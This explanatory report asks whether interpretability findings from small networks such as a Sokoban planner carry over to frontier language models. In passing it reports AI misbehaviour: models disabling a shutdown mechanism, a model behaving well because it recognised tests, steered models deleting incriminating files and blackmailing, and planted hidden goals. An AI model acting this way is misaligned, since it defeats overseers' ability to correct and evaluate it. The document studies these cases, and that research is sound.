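Whether a finding holds in larger models also depends on the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn the pattern in artificial sequences of tokens. Removing all the induction heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performing at chance and severely impaired one with 3 billion, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect.

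The two kinds of head may also be related. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start as induction heads during training, while the reverse never happens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue patterns of abstract variables instead of particular tokens. The output of these heads resembles a function vector.

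The circuit appears in every larger model these studies examined, but the claim about its importance only partly held. The same could happen with planning. If researchers found something like path channels in a language-model agent, they would still have to show that the agent's planning depends on them.

### Modular addition and group operations

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour dial. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. It places each number on a circle, adds the two angles, and gives every candidate answer c a score that is roughly

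score(c) = sum over several k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each frequency k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. With k = 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as high. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. Networks of this kind use three to eight frequencies, so only the right answer scores high on all of them.

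Chughtai and colleagues asked whether other small networks solve related problems in the same way. One of their tasks concerned the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network saw two reorderings and had to predict the result of combining them. The researchers worked out an algorithm that covers this task and modular addition alike:

1. Replace each input with a matrix, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining the inputs.
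2. Multiply the two matrices.
3. Compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer, and choose the one that fits best.

In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and this becomes the method with angles.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven such tasks, with four random starting points for each, and report that all the networks used this algorithm. But most of the tasks allow several suitable sets of matrices, and networks with the same architecture and training data learned different sets, and even different numbers of sets, depending on the random starting point. The results support weak universality and count against the strong version. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that interpreting one network is not enough to understand how others behave. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation for modular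 addition, where the random initial weights determine which frequencies a network uses.

Other researchers then disputed whether the networks share an algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that average the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles, so the network can work out the answer from it. This is easier for ordinary network layers because it requires only absolute values, while adding angles requires multiplication. The training settings influence which method a network learns, and some networks learn both. For reorderings, another group examined networks trained under the same conditions as those of Chughtai and colleagues and found a different algorithm from the one Chughtai's group had described.

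McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, claim to reconcile these accounts. They describe each neuron as responding to a set of possible answers that are similar in some respect, and the network as finding the right answer where many such sets overlap. Adding angles and averaging positions are then two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. They found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, across different architectures and training settings.

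Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how abstractly one describes them. A more abstract description fits more networks but gives less detail about each. Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme and then write words that lead up to it, and the Sokoban network extends routes backwards from targets. One could describe both as working backwards from a goal, but a researcher could not learn from that description where either network stores its plan, or what would make it abandon one.

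The clock-like method has counterparts in language models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that pretrained models represent numbers with features that repeat at regular intervals, like positions on a dial. Some layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while others mainly do modular addition, such as finding whether the answer is odd or even. This resembles the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that GPT-J and two other language models use the clock method itself. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B use such features to compute sums.

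These results are encouraging because a toy network suggested what to look for in much larger models trained on ordinary text. But the toy network would have been a poor guide to some details. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts, where one might have expected a circle of the matching size. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on addition learned only some of the periodic features and were less accurate than pretrained ones. The problem went away when they gave an untrained model the pretrained models' token representations before training it.

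Whether small models learn these features can depend on choices that seem incidental. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition and found that whether they learned the features depended on how the text was divided into tokens. When the answer was a single token, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) also influenced what the model learned. How language models do arithmetic is also unsettled. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) cites a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, who attribute it to a "bag of heuristics".

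### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic used toy networks in 2022 to study *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network with two dimensions can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the activity is an arrow of length 1 in that feature's direction. The arrow measures 1 along that direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. If the network sets negative values to zero, only the active feature remains. But when two features are active together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if the features are seldom active at the same time.

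In a network with superposition, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Olah regarded superposition as the main obstacle to understanding language models, because it hides the kinds of larger structure he and his colleagues had found in image-recognition networks.

The idea of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to rewrite another model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers used closely related networks, called transcoders, to find rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If superposition works in language models as it does in toy networks, an autoencoder should separate the overlapping features.

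Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to describe any activity in a model in interpretable terms. The technique worked on frontier models, and researchers improved how accurately it reconstructed activity. But reconstruction accuracy did not measure how useful the features were. The team had predicted that classifiers built from these features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. When Anthropic researchers wanted to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested, sparse autoencoders did not work better than simple steering.

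The DeepMind team therefore gave this research lower priority. It still considers the technique powerful for finding things researchers did not know to look for, such as a hidden goal or the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better to build a dataset for it.

The disappointing results count against the method more than against the idea of superposition. An autoencoder might separate features badly, or it might separate them well and still not help with a practical task. The DeepMind team still lists superposition among the few topics that have remained relevant for years and across architectures.

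The episode also shows a limit of tests with known answers. The designers of a toy network choose its features, so they can check whether an autoencoder recovers them. Nobody has a list of the correct features for a language model, and success in a toy network would not show that autoencoders are useful in a large one. Similarly, a method that correctly identifies plans in a Sokoban agent could fail to be useful in a larger model.

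### Board positions in Othello models

Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and found that it represented the state of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then showed that a linear probe can read this representation and that editing it changes the network's behaviour. A network trained only to predict the next move can thus learn to represent the situation that produces the moves.

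This finding has influenced research on larger models mainly by suggesting what to look for. Ma and Rui cite it, along with the work on chess networks, as a reason to ask whether language models plan. In the closest test on a larger model, Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of a grid from GPT-OSS-20B.

There is some evidence that a general-purpose model represents a board-like world, but not the causal evidence that made the Othello result convincing. The comparison is also imperfect because the Othello network had to infer the board from the moves, while GPT-OSS-20B received the map as text.

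### Misleading probes in Sokoban and in rhyming couplets

In two of the planning studies described earlier, interventions showed that the probe results were misleading. The comparison between these studies is this report's own.

In Sokoban, the probes read a plan that the network uses, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. In the rhyming couplets, the probes read correct information at the line break, but most of the models hardly used it there.

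In at least six of Ma and Rui's 14 models, probes predicted the rhyme clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. These were all four sizes of Gemma-3 and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Replacing the activity at the line break in every layer at once changed the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It did so no more than 2% of the time in the other five models, so anyone relying on the probes alone would have been wrong about those five.

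Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may pick up information about the rhyme simply because the models attend strongly to the rhyme word from that position. Hanna and Ameisen showed that Qwen3 models use information from the end of the first line by changing that information, but the models apparently take it from the rhyme word and not from the line break.

The warning about probes is older than both studies. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites papers from 2019 and 2022 on their limitations. It adds that a model may contain information about the future because that information helps with the current prediction. In Olah's example from image recognition, a network may detect a dog's snout, fur and eyes in one layer and combine them into a dog's head only in the next. A linear probe on the earlier layer will still find a "dog detector", because those parts together predict a dog's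 head very well.

Research on small planners therefore confirmed a problem that had already been discovered, but it let researchers trace the problem further. Taufeeque and colleagues had labelled most of the network's channels, so they could identify what the probes had misclassified as the plan. Ma and Rui showed that most models make little use of the information at the line break, but their explanation of how it got there is still a hypothesis.

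### What the record leaves out

These cases are not a representative sample, and the true rate of success is probably lower than they suggest. Induction heads and the clock method are well known partly because researchers kept finding them in new models. Researchers who look for a small model's mechanism in a large model and don't find it have less reason to publish, and may not be able to tell whether the mechanism is absent or their search was inadequate.

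Researchers who expect to find a particular mechanism may also mistake something else for it. Yin and Steinhardt think that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from function-vector heads, because the two kinds resemble each other. Similarly, a researcher looking for path channels in a language model could mistake any activity that happens to correlate with the model's future actions for a path channel.

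The larger models in these studies are also much smaller than frontier models. The largest that Yin and Steinhardt tested had about 7 billion parameters, and the Llama model in the work on addition had 8 billion. Sparse autoencoders are the exception, since researchers have applied them to frontier models, but they are a method for studying models rather than a mechanism found inside them.

Extending the induction head and Othello findings to larger models also involved a smaller change in architecture and training than extending a Sokoban finding would. In both cases, the small and large models were transformers that learned to predict the next item in a sequence. The Sokoban network has a different architecture and learned from reward.

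None of the studies discussed here shows that a planning mechanism from a game-playing network also appears in a frontier model. To test whether one does, researchers would need a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. One prediction, based on the Sokoban network, is that when an agent's plan runs into an obstacle, the steps nearest the obstacle should weaken first and the earlier steps afterwards. Researchers could look for that order in a language-model agent if they could read several steps of its plan at once, but the decoder for GPT-OSS-20B could not do this reliably.

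## The argument that frontier planning differs too much

Nobody has yet tested such a prediction on a frontier agent, and some researchers doubt that this kind of work deserves much effort. They argue that frontier agents differ from puzzle-playing networks in so many ways that we probably can't learn much about one by studying the other. This may be true of only some lessons, because a method developed on a small network can still work on a frontier agent even when the two don't share a mechanism. It therefore helps to consider the differences one at a time.

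### Who discounts toy models

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described "robustly useful settings" for research. These settings look promising from several points of view, often because they resemble important aspects of future systems, so a researcher who explores one is likely to find something important. The team excludes toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 small, and constructed model organisms because it considers them so artificial and so far from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. It still thinks there can be great projects in these settings, but expects them to make a more convincing case that they serve a safety goal.

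Nanda had made a similar point a few months earlier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that interpreting small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, as some researchers still do, "isn't super productive anymore". He had done this kind of work himself when he reverse-engineered the network that adds numbers modulo 113. He wants the field to spread its effort more widely, but he doesn't think anyone can confidently call one level of study useless.

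In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) urges his colleagues to analyse problems that matter, and not only toy problems that illustrate a method. He defends interpretability against people who dismiss it, but he cannot yet point to a case where it made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause.

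However, one of the successes Potts lists supports the study of toy models. He credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, a type of language model that competes with the transformer. Researchers first found induction heads in transformers with only two layers. Studying a toy network has therefore helped people design useful models, though it improved the models' performance rather than their safety.

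In an older debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Nanda faced two more sceptical safety researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. The sceptics argued that ambitious interpretability will eventually have to deal with properties that the most powerful systems have and current ones lack. Planning came up as a possible example, since GPT-4 seemed to do something like planning or search, but it was much less clear that smaller language models did.

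None of these remarks is specifically about small planners. Whether they apply to the Sokoban network depends on which of its differences from frontier systems matter, and for what purpose.

### A plan without a map

The Sokoban network's memory has a place for every square, and the network stores a future push at the square where the push will happen. Researchers therefore knew where to look and what to ask about each square.

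A language model's activations follow the text instead, with a set for each token it has read or written and none for the tokens to come. The model cannot keep its plan for step 20 of a task at step 20, because that text doesn't exist yet. It has to keep the plan at earlier tokens, perhaps at a line break or spread over many of them.

This difference probably means that the Sokoban mechanism does not carry over to frontier planning. Its weights lengthen a route by passing activity from one square to the next, so it cannot work without squares. One regularity probably does not carry over either, namely that a network stores each step of a plan at the place where the step will happen. Other regularities do not depend on location. For example, a network could abandon a blocked plan from the blocked end backwards as long as the plan's steps have an order.

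This argument is weaker against the method. Taufeeque and colleagues set two conditions for a plan representation, prediction and causality. Neither requires a grid, and researchers have applied much the same tests to rhymes, which have no map. But someone has to specify the hypothetical future situation in which the agent would act. This is easy in Sokoban ("a box comes to this square"), but nobody can list all the situations an agent might meet while investigating a slow program.

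One result from Sokoban suggests that interpreting an agent's plans becomes much harder when the question is less tied to a particular location. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict which box and which target would come next. These scored 74 and 54 out of 100, but editing the representations they read changed the agent's action to match in only about 5% of cases, compared with 49% for box directions. The link to location can't be the whole explanation, because the probe for the player's own path also worked square by square and reached only 7%. Still, an overseer would usually care more about the order in which an agent tackles its subtasks than about the direction of a single push, and the method was weak on subtask order even in a small network.

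The map doesn't affect the claim that training on reward alone can produce a planner, because one example is enough to establish it. A sceptic could reply that the map made planning unusually easy to learn. If so, the Sokoban network would be weaker evidence about how often other networks learn to plan, but a single example can't establish that anyway.

### A plan that is partly outside the network

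Nanda told 80,000 Hours that writing helps a language model so much because it lets the model perform more steps in sequence. A model with 100 layers can perform at most about 100 steps before it produces a word, and he thinks the number is closer to five or ten in practice. Each time the model writes a word and reads it back, it can go through its layers again, so it could perform millions of steps.

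The Sokoban network faces a similar limit, with only nine layers of sequential computation per move. It gets around this by carrying its memory from one move to the next. In both systems the plan lasts beyond a single pass through the network, though the Sokoban network stores it in internal activations and a frontier agent stores much of it in text.

Even a complete account of one pass through a frontier model would therefore miss much of the plan. Someone who wants to know what the agent investigating the slow program will do next would do better to read its saved notes. Findings about how a small network stores a long plan internally, whether they describe a mechanism or a regularity, are of little use for a plan that the agent has written down.

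The logic of causal intervention does carry over to models that reason in text, because researchers can edit text too. In the same interview, Nanda describes work by Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar on which sentences in a model's reasoning matter. Suppose a model, halfway through a maths problem, writes that its last step may have been wrong. The researchers let it continue 100 times from just before that sentence and 100 times from just after it. If it gets the right answer more often when the sentence is included, the sentence helped. Editing a route in the Sokoban network follows the same logic, but it is so general that research on small planners deserves little credit for it.

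This difference between the systems may also shrink. Nanda guessed in 2025 that reading a model's chain of thought would remain valuable for perhaps one to three more years. He said it could stop being useful if, for example, developers let models think in lists of numbers instead of words. The network would then carry a long plan from step to step in its internal activity, as the Sokoban network does. GPT-6 Astra's looped design may be a small move in this direction.

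Nanda's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in numbers, but finds the problem hard to study productively because nobody knows what such models will look like. A small recurrent planner is a working example of a network that keeps a long plan in numbers, and researchers could practise on it now. Whether that practice would help depends on how similar future models are to the planner, which is the same uncertainty that concerns the team.

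### Goals that arrive in words

The goal in Sokoban is the same on every level, and an ordinary search program can find a correct solution on small boards. A frontier agent's goal is given in language and may be vague or include incompatible requirements.

As an example, Nanda told 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of easy maths problems and told them partway through that they would soon be shut down. The models could disable the shutdown, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow it. This looked like self-preservation, but when Senthooran Rajamanoharan, from Nanda's team, read a model's reasoning, he found that it was mostly trying to finish the problems. Sometimes it guessed that getting past the shutdown was the real task. When he told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it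 stopped resisting. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even after this clarification.

No search program could have computed the correct plan in this case, because it was unclear what the instructions required. The model had clearly disabled the shutdown, and the open question was why. Reading the plan from the model's activity would not have answered that. Studying the Sokoban network helps little with this question, because targets on the board start its routes, which doesn't explain how a sentence leads to a plan or what happens when two sentences conflict.

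The lack of a correct answer also makes methods harder to test. In Sokoban, researchers can tell the agent's mistakes from the method's. Nanda names the lack of a known truth as one of the main obstacles to interpreting language models. If a model says something false, it may be lying, mistaken, or blindly following a rule of thumb. A method could do very well in Sokoban, and researchers still wouldn't know whether it can distinguish these cases.

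Researchers don't need a correct plan to train a probe for plans. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on what the agent went on to do, good or bad. A language-model agent leaves a record of the commands it runs and the tools it calls, and researchers can score a probe against that record in the same way. When a probe detects a bad plan, they can tell whether the agent had that plan or the probe was wrong, unless the agent didn't act on it.

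Researchers can also plant a known answer in a language model. At Anthropic, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most of the teams succeeded. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, whom Nanda supervised, built a simpler version. They taught a model to give hints for a secret word, as in the game Taboo, using examples that never contained the word. Several techniques then recovered the word a decent fraction of the time.

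Language models deliberately given a secret word or a hidden goal reduce the small planner's advantage, because researchers can check their findings against a known answer in these models too. The small planner still has some advantage because its plan is a sequence of steps that researchers can check one by one, whereas a secret word or a hidden goal has no such steps to check. The DeepMind team also points out that the teams in the hidden-goal exercise had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of them found the goal by what amounted to a clever text search. That might not work on a goal that nobody planted.

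Researchers can disagree about a network's mechanism even when the correct answer can be computed. In the dispute over networks that combine reorderings, the right output was never in doubt, yet Nanda is not entirely sure that even the third published account of the mechanism is correct.

Researchers have also used a game-playing system to study a problem that overseers of very capable AI may face, which is that the system knows something people don't. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues found chess problems that DeepMind's AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not. They extracted a concept from AlphaZero that explained its moves and taught it to the grandmasters, who felt they had learned something. AlphaZero's goal and environment differ from a language model's as much as a small planner's do, although AlphaZero is not a small planner itself, because its designers built search into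 it. Nanda knows of no other case in which researchers have extracted superhuman knowledge like this, and he thinks chess is easier than most subjects.

### Deception and behaviour under test

A system that deceives its overseers, or behaves well only during tests, needs some representation of overseers or tests, but the Sokoban network's input contains only walls, boxes, targets and a player.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much such knowledge can matter. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by steering, the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team that describes this case notes that the steering itself may have pushed the model towards misbehaviour,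 but does not think it did. According to the team, researchers had predicted for years that models would behave well in order to pass tests, but had seen only minor signs of this before 2025, so even earlier language models would have been poor subjects for studying it.

Nanda expects some findings to last longer than others as models grow and change. He told 80,000 Hours that models strongly tend to represent concepts as directions in their activity, and that he expects this to continue in new architectures. But he would not be surprised if an ordinary language model and a reasoning model represented deception in meaningfully different ways. If a finding about deception might not carry over even between two language models, a Sokoban network can hardly provide one that applies to either.

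This difference rules out more kinds of lessons than the others do. Researchers can use a small planner to prove that training on reward can produce planning, but not that it can produce deception, because the network lacks what deception requires. For the same reason, it contains no mechanism of deception for them to study.

Defenders of research on small agents can answer that simple planning circuits may be parts of larger ones. A model that waits to misbehave until nobody is watching has to store a planned step while it does something else. The Sokoban network does a harmless version of this when it delays moving one box until another has crossed the same square. A reliable way to detect delayed plans would be useful in any system.

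This answer assumes that large networks build complicated behaviour out of simple parts that researchers can still recognise. Induction heads give this assumption some support, since they also appear in much larger models than the ones where researchers discovered them. But nobody has shown that large networks build planning this way. Nanda also thinks deception may have no clear representation of its own and may emerge from many simple heuristics. If so, knowing how one network postpones a move would not help researchers much in understanding deception.

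One alternative is to train a language model to be deceptive and test whether interpretability tools can detect it, but the sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argue that this would misjudge the tools however the model is trained. If the model's builders are allowed only limited methods, such as ordinary fine-tuning, the deception they plant may be easier to detect than deception that arises naturally. If they are allowed any method, they can optimise the model against the tools, which may then miss the planted deception even though they would have caught a natural case.

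Nobody deliberately built the planner into the Sokoban network, so it avoids this dilemma, but only because it isn't deceptive. The DeepMind team's view of constructed model organisms is close to the sceptics' view. The team prefers models designed to show one specific property that matters for safety to attempts at a general stand-in for a misaligned future system.

### From 96 channels to millions of features

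One team could look at all 96 channels of the Sokoban network. Sparse autoencoders for language models commonly have around 100,000 features, according to Nanda, and the largest he has seen had 12 million or more. His team's set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 used about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3. Researchers still have to interpret a feature after an autoencoder finds it.

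In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt and Shlegeris raised a related problem. One can measure an explanation by replacing part of a model with it and seeing how much of the model's performance remains. But a high score may mean little, because GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a crude baseline. Much of predicting text depends on basic skills such as grammar, which both models have. By a rough estimate in the debate, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5, so it might explain only abilities that nobody worries about. Greenblatt therefore wanted explanations to recover about 99%.

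Nanda found this point compelling but doubted the threshold. He thought much of the difference between such models comes from a few crucial places where the better one gets something right, and researchers might be able to explain those without explaining the rest.

The account of the Sokoban network would not meet a standard like Greenblatt's either. Taufeeque and colleagues left 21 channels unlabelled, and the channels outside the plan still had some effect on how many levels the network solved. Hand inspection can leave important gaps even when researchers have time to look at everything.

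Frontier models are too large to inspect by hand, but this does not show that the other lessons fail. A large network could contain a familiar mechanism that nobody has found, and researchers may be able to find a plan without reading every part of the network. For the four additional Sokoban networks, Taufeeque and colleagues used a simple automatic method that labels a channel by how well it predicts future moves. Researchers could apply this method to far more channels with little extra work, provided that they can say what the channels should predict. For an open-ended task, they would again need a list of possible situations.

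The DeepMind team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics. If a plan belongs to the legible part, researchers could find it without explaining most of the network, as they did with the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wiblin asked Nanda about a worry he had heard from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that studying a model's smallest components may be like explaining the Second World War with particle physics. Nanda replied that doctors treat cancer using what they know about cells, which are also tiny compared with the body. He added that a model sometimes has a direction for something as abstract as the economic forces of wartime Britain, whereas no atom corresponds to those forces.

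Researchers also need to explain more of a network to support some claims than others. The sceptics in the debate thought interpretability could find strong evidence of deception much more easily than it could rule deception out. Researchers can show that an agent has a harmful plan by finding the plan and confirming by intervention that the agent uses it. To show that the agent has no such plan, they would have to know that none is hidden in the parts they haven't explained. The sceptics doubted that even a complete explanation would be enough, because understandable parts might interact in ways nobody foresaw. If so, the Sokoban network is a good place to practise finding plans, but success there gives little reason to trust a report that a frontier model has no harmful ones.

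### Whether difference implies irrelevance

With its missing step filled in, the argument from difference runs as follows:

1. Frontier agents lack some feature that small planners have, such as a memory laid out like a map.
2. A particular lesson from small planners holds only where that feature is present.
3. The lesson therefore does not hold for frontier agents.

The first premise is true, because all five differences are real. But difference alone does not show irrelevance, so the second premise needs separate support for each lesson. The premise is very plausible for the weights that extend a route square by square, because those weights depend on the map. It is false for the warning that a network may not use the information a probe can read from it, since researchers found the same problem with rhymes in language models. It does not undermine the claim that ordinary reinforcement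 learning can produce a planner, because that claim is about what training can do and does not depend on what happens inside any frontier agent.

Without the second premise, the argument would also count against research on today's frontier models, because they differ from future ones. The DeepMind team acknowledges this. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models, at least if they arrive soon, which is a judgement about which differences matter. It also says that when a model is far from future systems, most insights about it are not directly useful, and studying it mainly shows which methods work. Research that uses small planners to test methods could be defended in the same way.

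Sceptics can still argue from probability. Researchers rarely know which features a lesson depends on, and the lesson has to hold despite all five differences. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lesson has a 70% chance of holding despite any one difference, and that these chances are independent. It then has only a 17% chance of holding despite all five. The real chances are not independent, since several of the differences arise because frontier agents work in language, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. Even so, this is a fair reason to ask more of a toy-model project before starting it, as the DeepMind team does.

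Researchers could replace some of this guesswork with experiments that change one feature of a small planner at a time. They could train a transformer on Sokoban without limiting it to passing information between neighbouring squares, and check whether it still abandons a blocked route from the end backwards. They could state the goal in a short instruction that changes from level to level, such as which box to leave off its target, and check whether the same channels still carry the plan. Or they could let the agent save notes, and measure how much of the plan moves out of its internal activity. A solver could still find the right answer in each case. The Sokoban ResNet is a small start, because it has no memory between moves and a probe can still read its future moves. If a finding disappeared when researchers changed a single feature, the sceptics would be right about that finding, and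 researchers would know which feature it depended on.

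## Choosing between a small planner and a production-scale model

Before retraining a Sokoban agent with one feature changed, a team has to decide whether it should work on a larger model instead. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has published a detailed procedure for deciding what to work on. That team ranks toy models low, but other researchers can apply the procedure to a small-planner project and may reach a different conclusion.

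### From a safety goal to a task for today

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* starts from a theory of change, an account of how research could help advanced AI go well, for example by helping us catch an AI that schemes against us. Researchers then choose a *North Star*, a narrower goal that would be real progress, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so researchers also need a *proxy task* that they can attempt on today's models and score objectively. For example, Marks and colleagues challenged teams to find a model's hidden goal.

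A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star. In his talk, Nanda says that an objective test makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves about whether a finding is true, and that the connection to a North Star gives them a reason to think it is useful. Before starting a project, he also checks whether it lies on the critical path to AI going well, suits the skills of interpretability researchers, and concerns something they can study on today's models.

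After choosing a task, the team tries the simplest methods first. It prompts the model, reads its chain of thought, steers it, or trains a probe. It may also start the model's answer with words like "My secret plan is" and let the model continue. This turned out to be the best available way to extract secret knowledge. The team wants researchers to develop new methods only after these have failed.

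Researchers can also start from curiosity, without a proxy task. The team asks them to choose a setting that resembles future systems, set a time limit in advance, and look for a proxy task when the time is up. The team's own target is two weeks. Researchers who want to continue without a task may extend the limit once.

For example, in a project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that they differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

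Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from the mechanism in their Sokoban network that stronger memory weights would let it solve larger boards. The network did solve them, which is good reason to think their account is largely true. The account's usefulness is harder to show. If the ultimate aim is to find out what goal a system has, tracing the routes of a network whose goal is already known is a poor proxy. A better one would be to train several small planners with different goals and ask a blinded team to tell them apart.

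### What steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering the model against awareness of being tested raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives details of the experiment that make the result more modest than these figures alone would support.

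The main tests were 100 "honeypots", scenarios that give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model has been sharing its employer's techniques with students. It learns that a compliance scan may expose this, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

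The researchers then looked for directions in the model's activity that might represent this awareness. They took ten from a sparse autoencoder and made four from pairs of short prompts. One pair contrasted an assistant being tested with an assistant having a conversation. They tested each direction by steering the model away from it at every token.

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The effect on its behaviour varied between directions and between sets of tests.

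| Set of tests | How often the unsteered model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9%; for most directions 0 or 1–5% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

So the 8% comes from the most effective directions on the most responsive tests. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength, which produced no misaligned actions. This is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. But they could not rule out that some of the directions represent something about ethics as well as awareness of tests. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the steered model deleted them without discussing whether it should. Anthropic thinks the steering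 may simply have impaired its reasoning.

In the system card, Anthropic also interprets the behaviour more cautiously than the DeepMind team does. The team describes a model that chose the ethical action to pass the test, but Anthropic points out that recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles, with no strategy involved. The steered Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved no more than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests. By this evidence, Sonnet 4.5 had really improved, though by less than a score of 0% implied.

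A company about to release a model needs to know that, and it could not have learned it from a toy planner, which cannot recognise a test. The problem has continued since Sonnet 4.5. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested.

The method, however, doesn't require a network of any particular size, because it consists of subtracting one average or example from another. Ulisse Mini, who studied the maze-solving agent, also helped write the 2023 paper on steering language models that Ma and Rui cite as a source for the technique. Researchers could therefore have practised this kind of steering on a small agent, but they would have needed a frontier model to learn anything about awareness of tests.

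### Curiosity and the two-week limit

In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objects that planning of this kind steers people away from important discoveries. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. He argues that open-ended curiosity has often led to the deepest results, and that it is nearly impossible to give a theory of change for them beforehand.

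Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team, however, accepts that undirected research may produce a larger share of the greatest breakthroughs. It thinks some of the field should do such research, though its members disagree about how much. The team expects researchers to do too much of it anyway, because they enjoy it most.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives a different reason to want deep understanding. He warns that, in the worst case, an AI might in effect encrypt its thoughts and pass every evaluation people devise. Simple methods would then find nothing, and researchers who had settled for them once they worked on today's models would have nothing better to use.

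The way the Sonnet 4.5 result came about also supports the defenders of curiosity. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. They did not start from a proxy task. In another project connected with Lindsey's team, researchers spent a month or two on a vague question, what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent it. Only then could they ask whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project.

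The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser rules because it has excellent judgement and is often among the first to look inside a new frontier model, where there is a good chance of finding something interesting. Most researchers don't have that access. When the DeepMind team explored transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, it found oddities such as a model writing "My trust in reality is fading", but its members felt much less productive until they had a North Star, or guiding goal, in mind.

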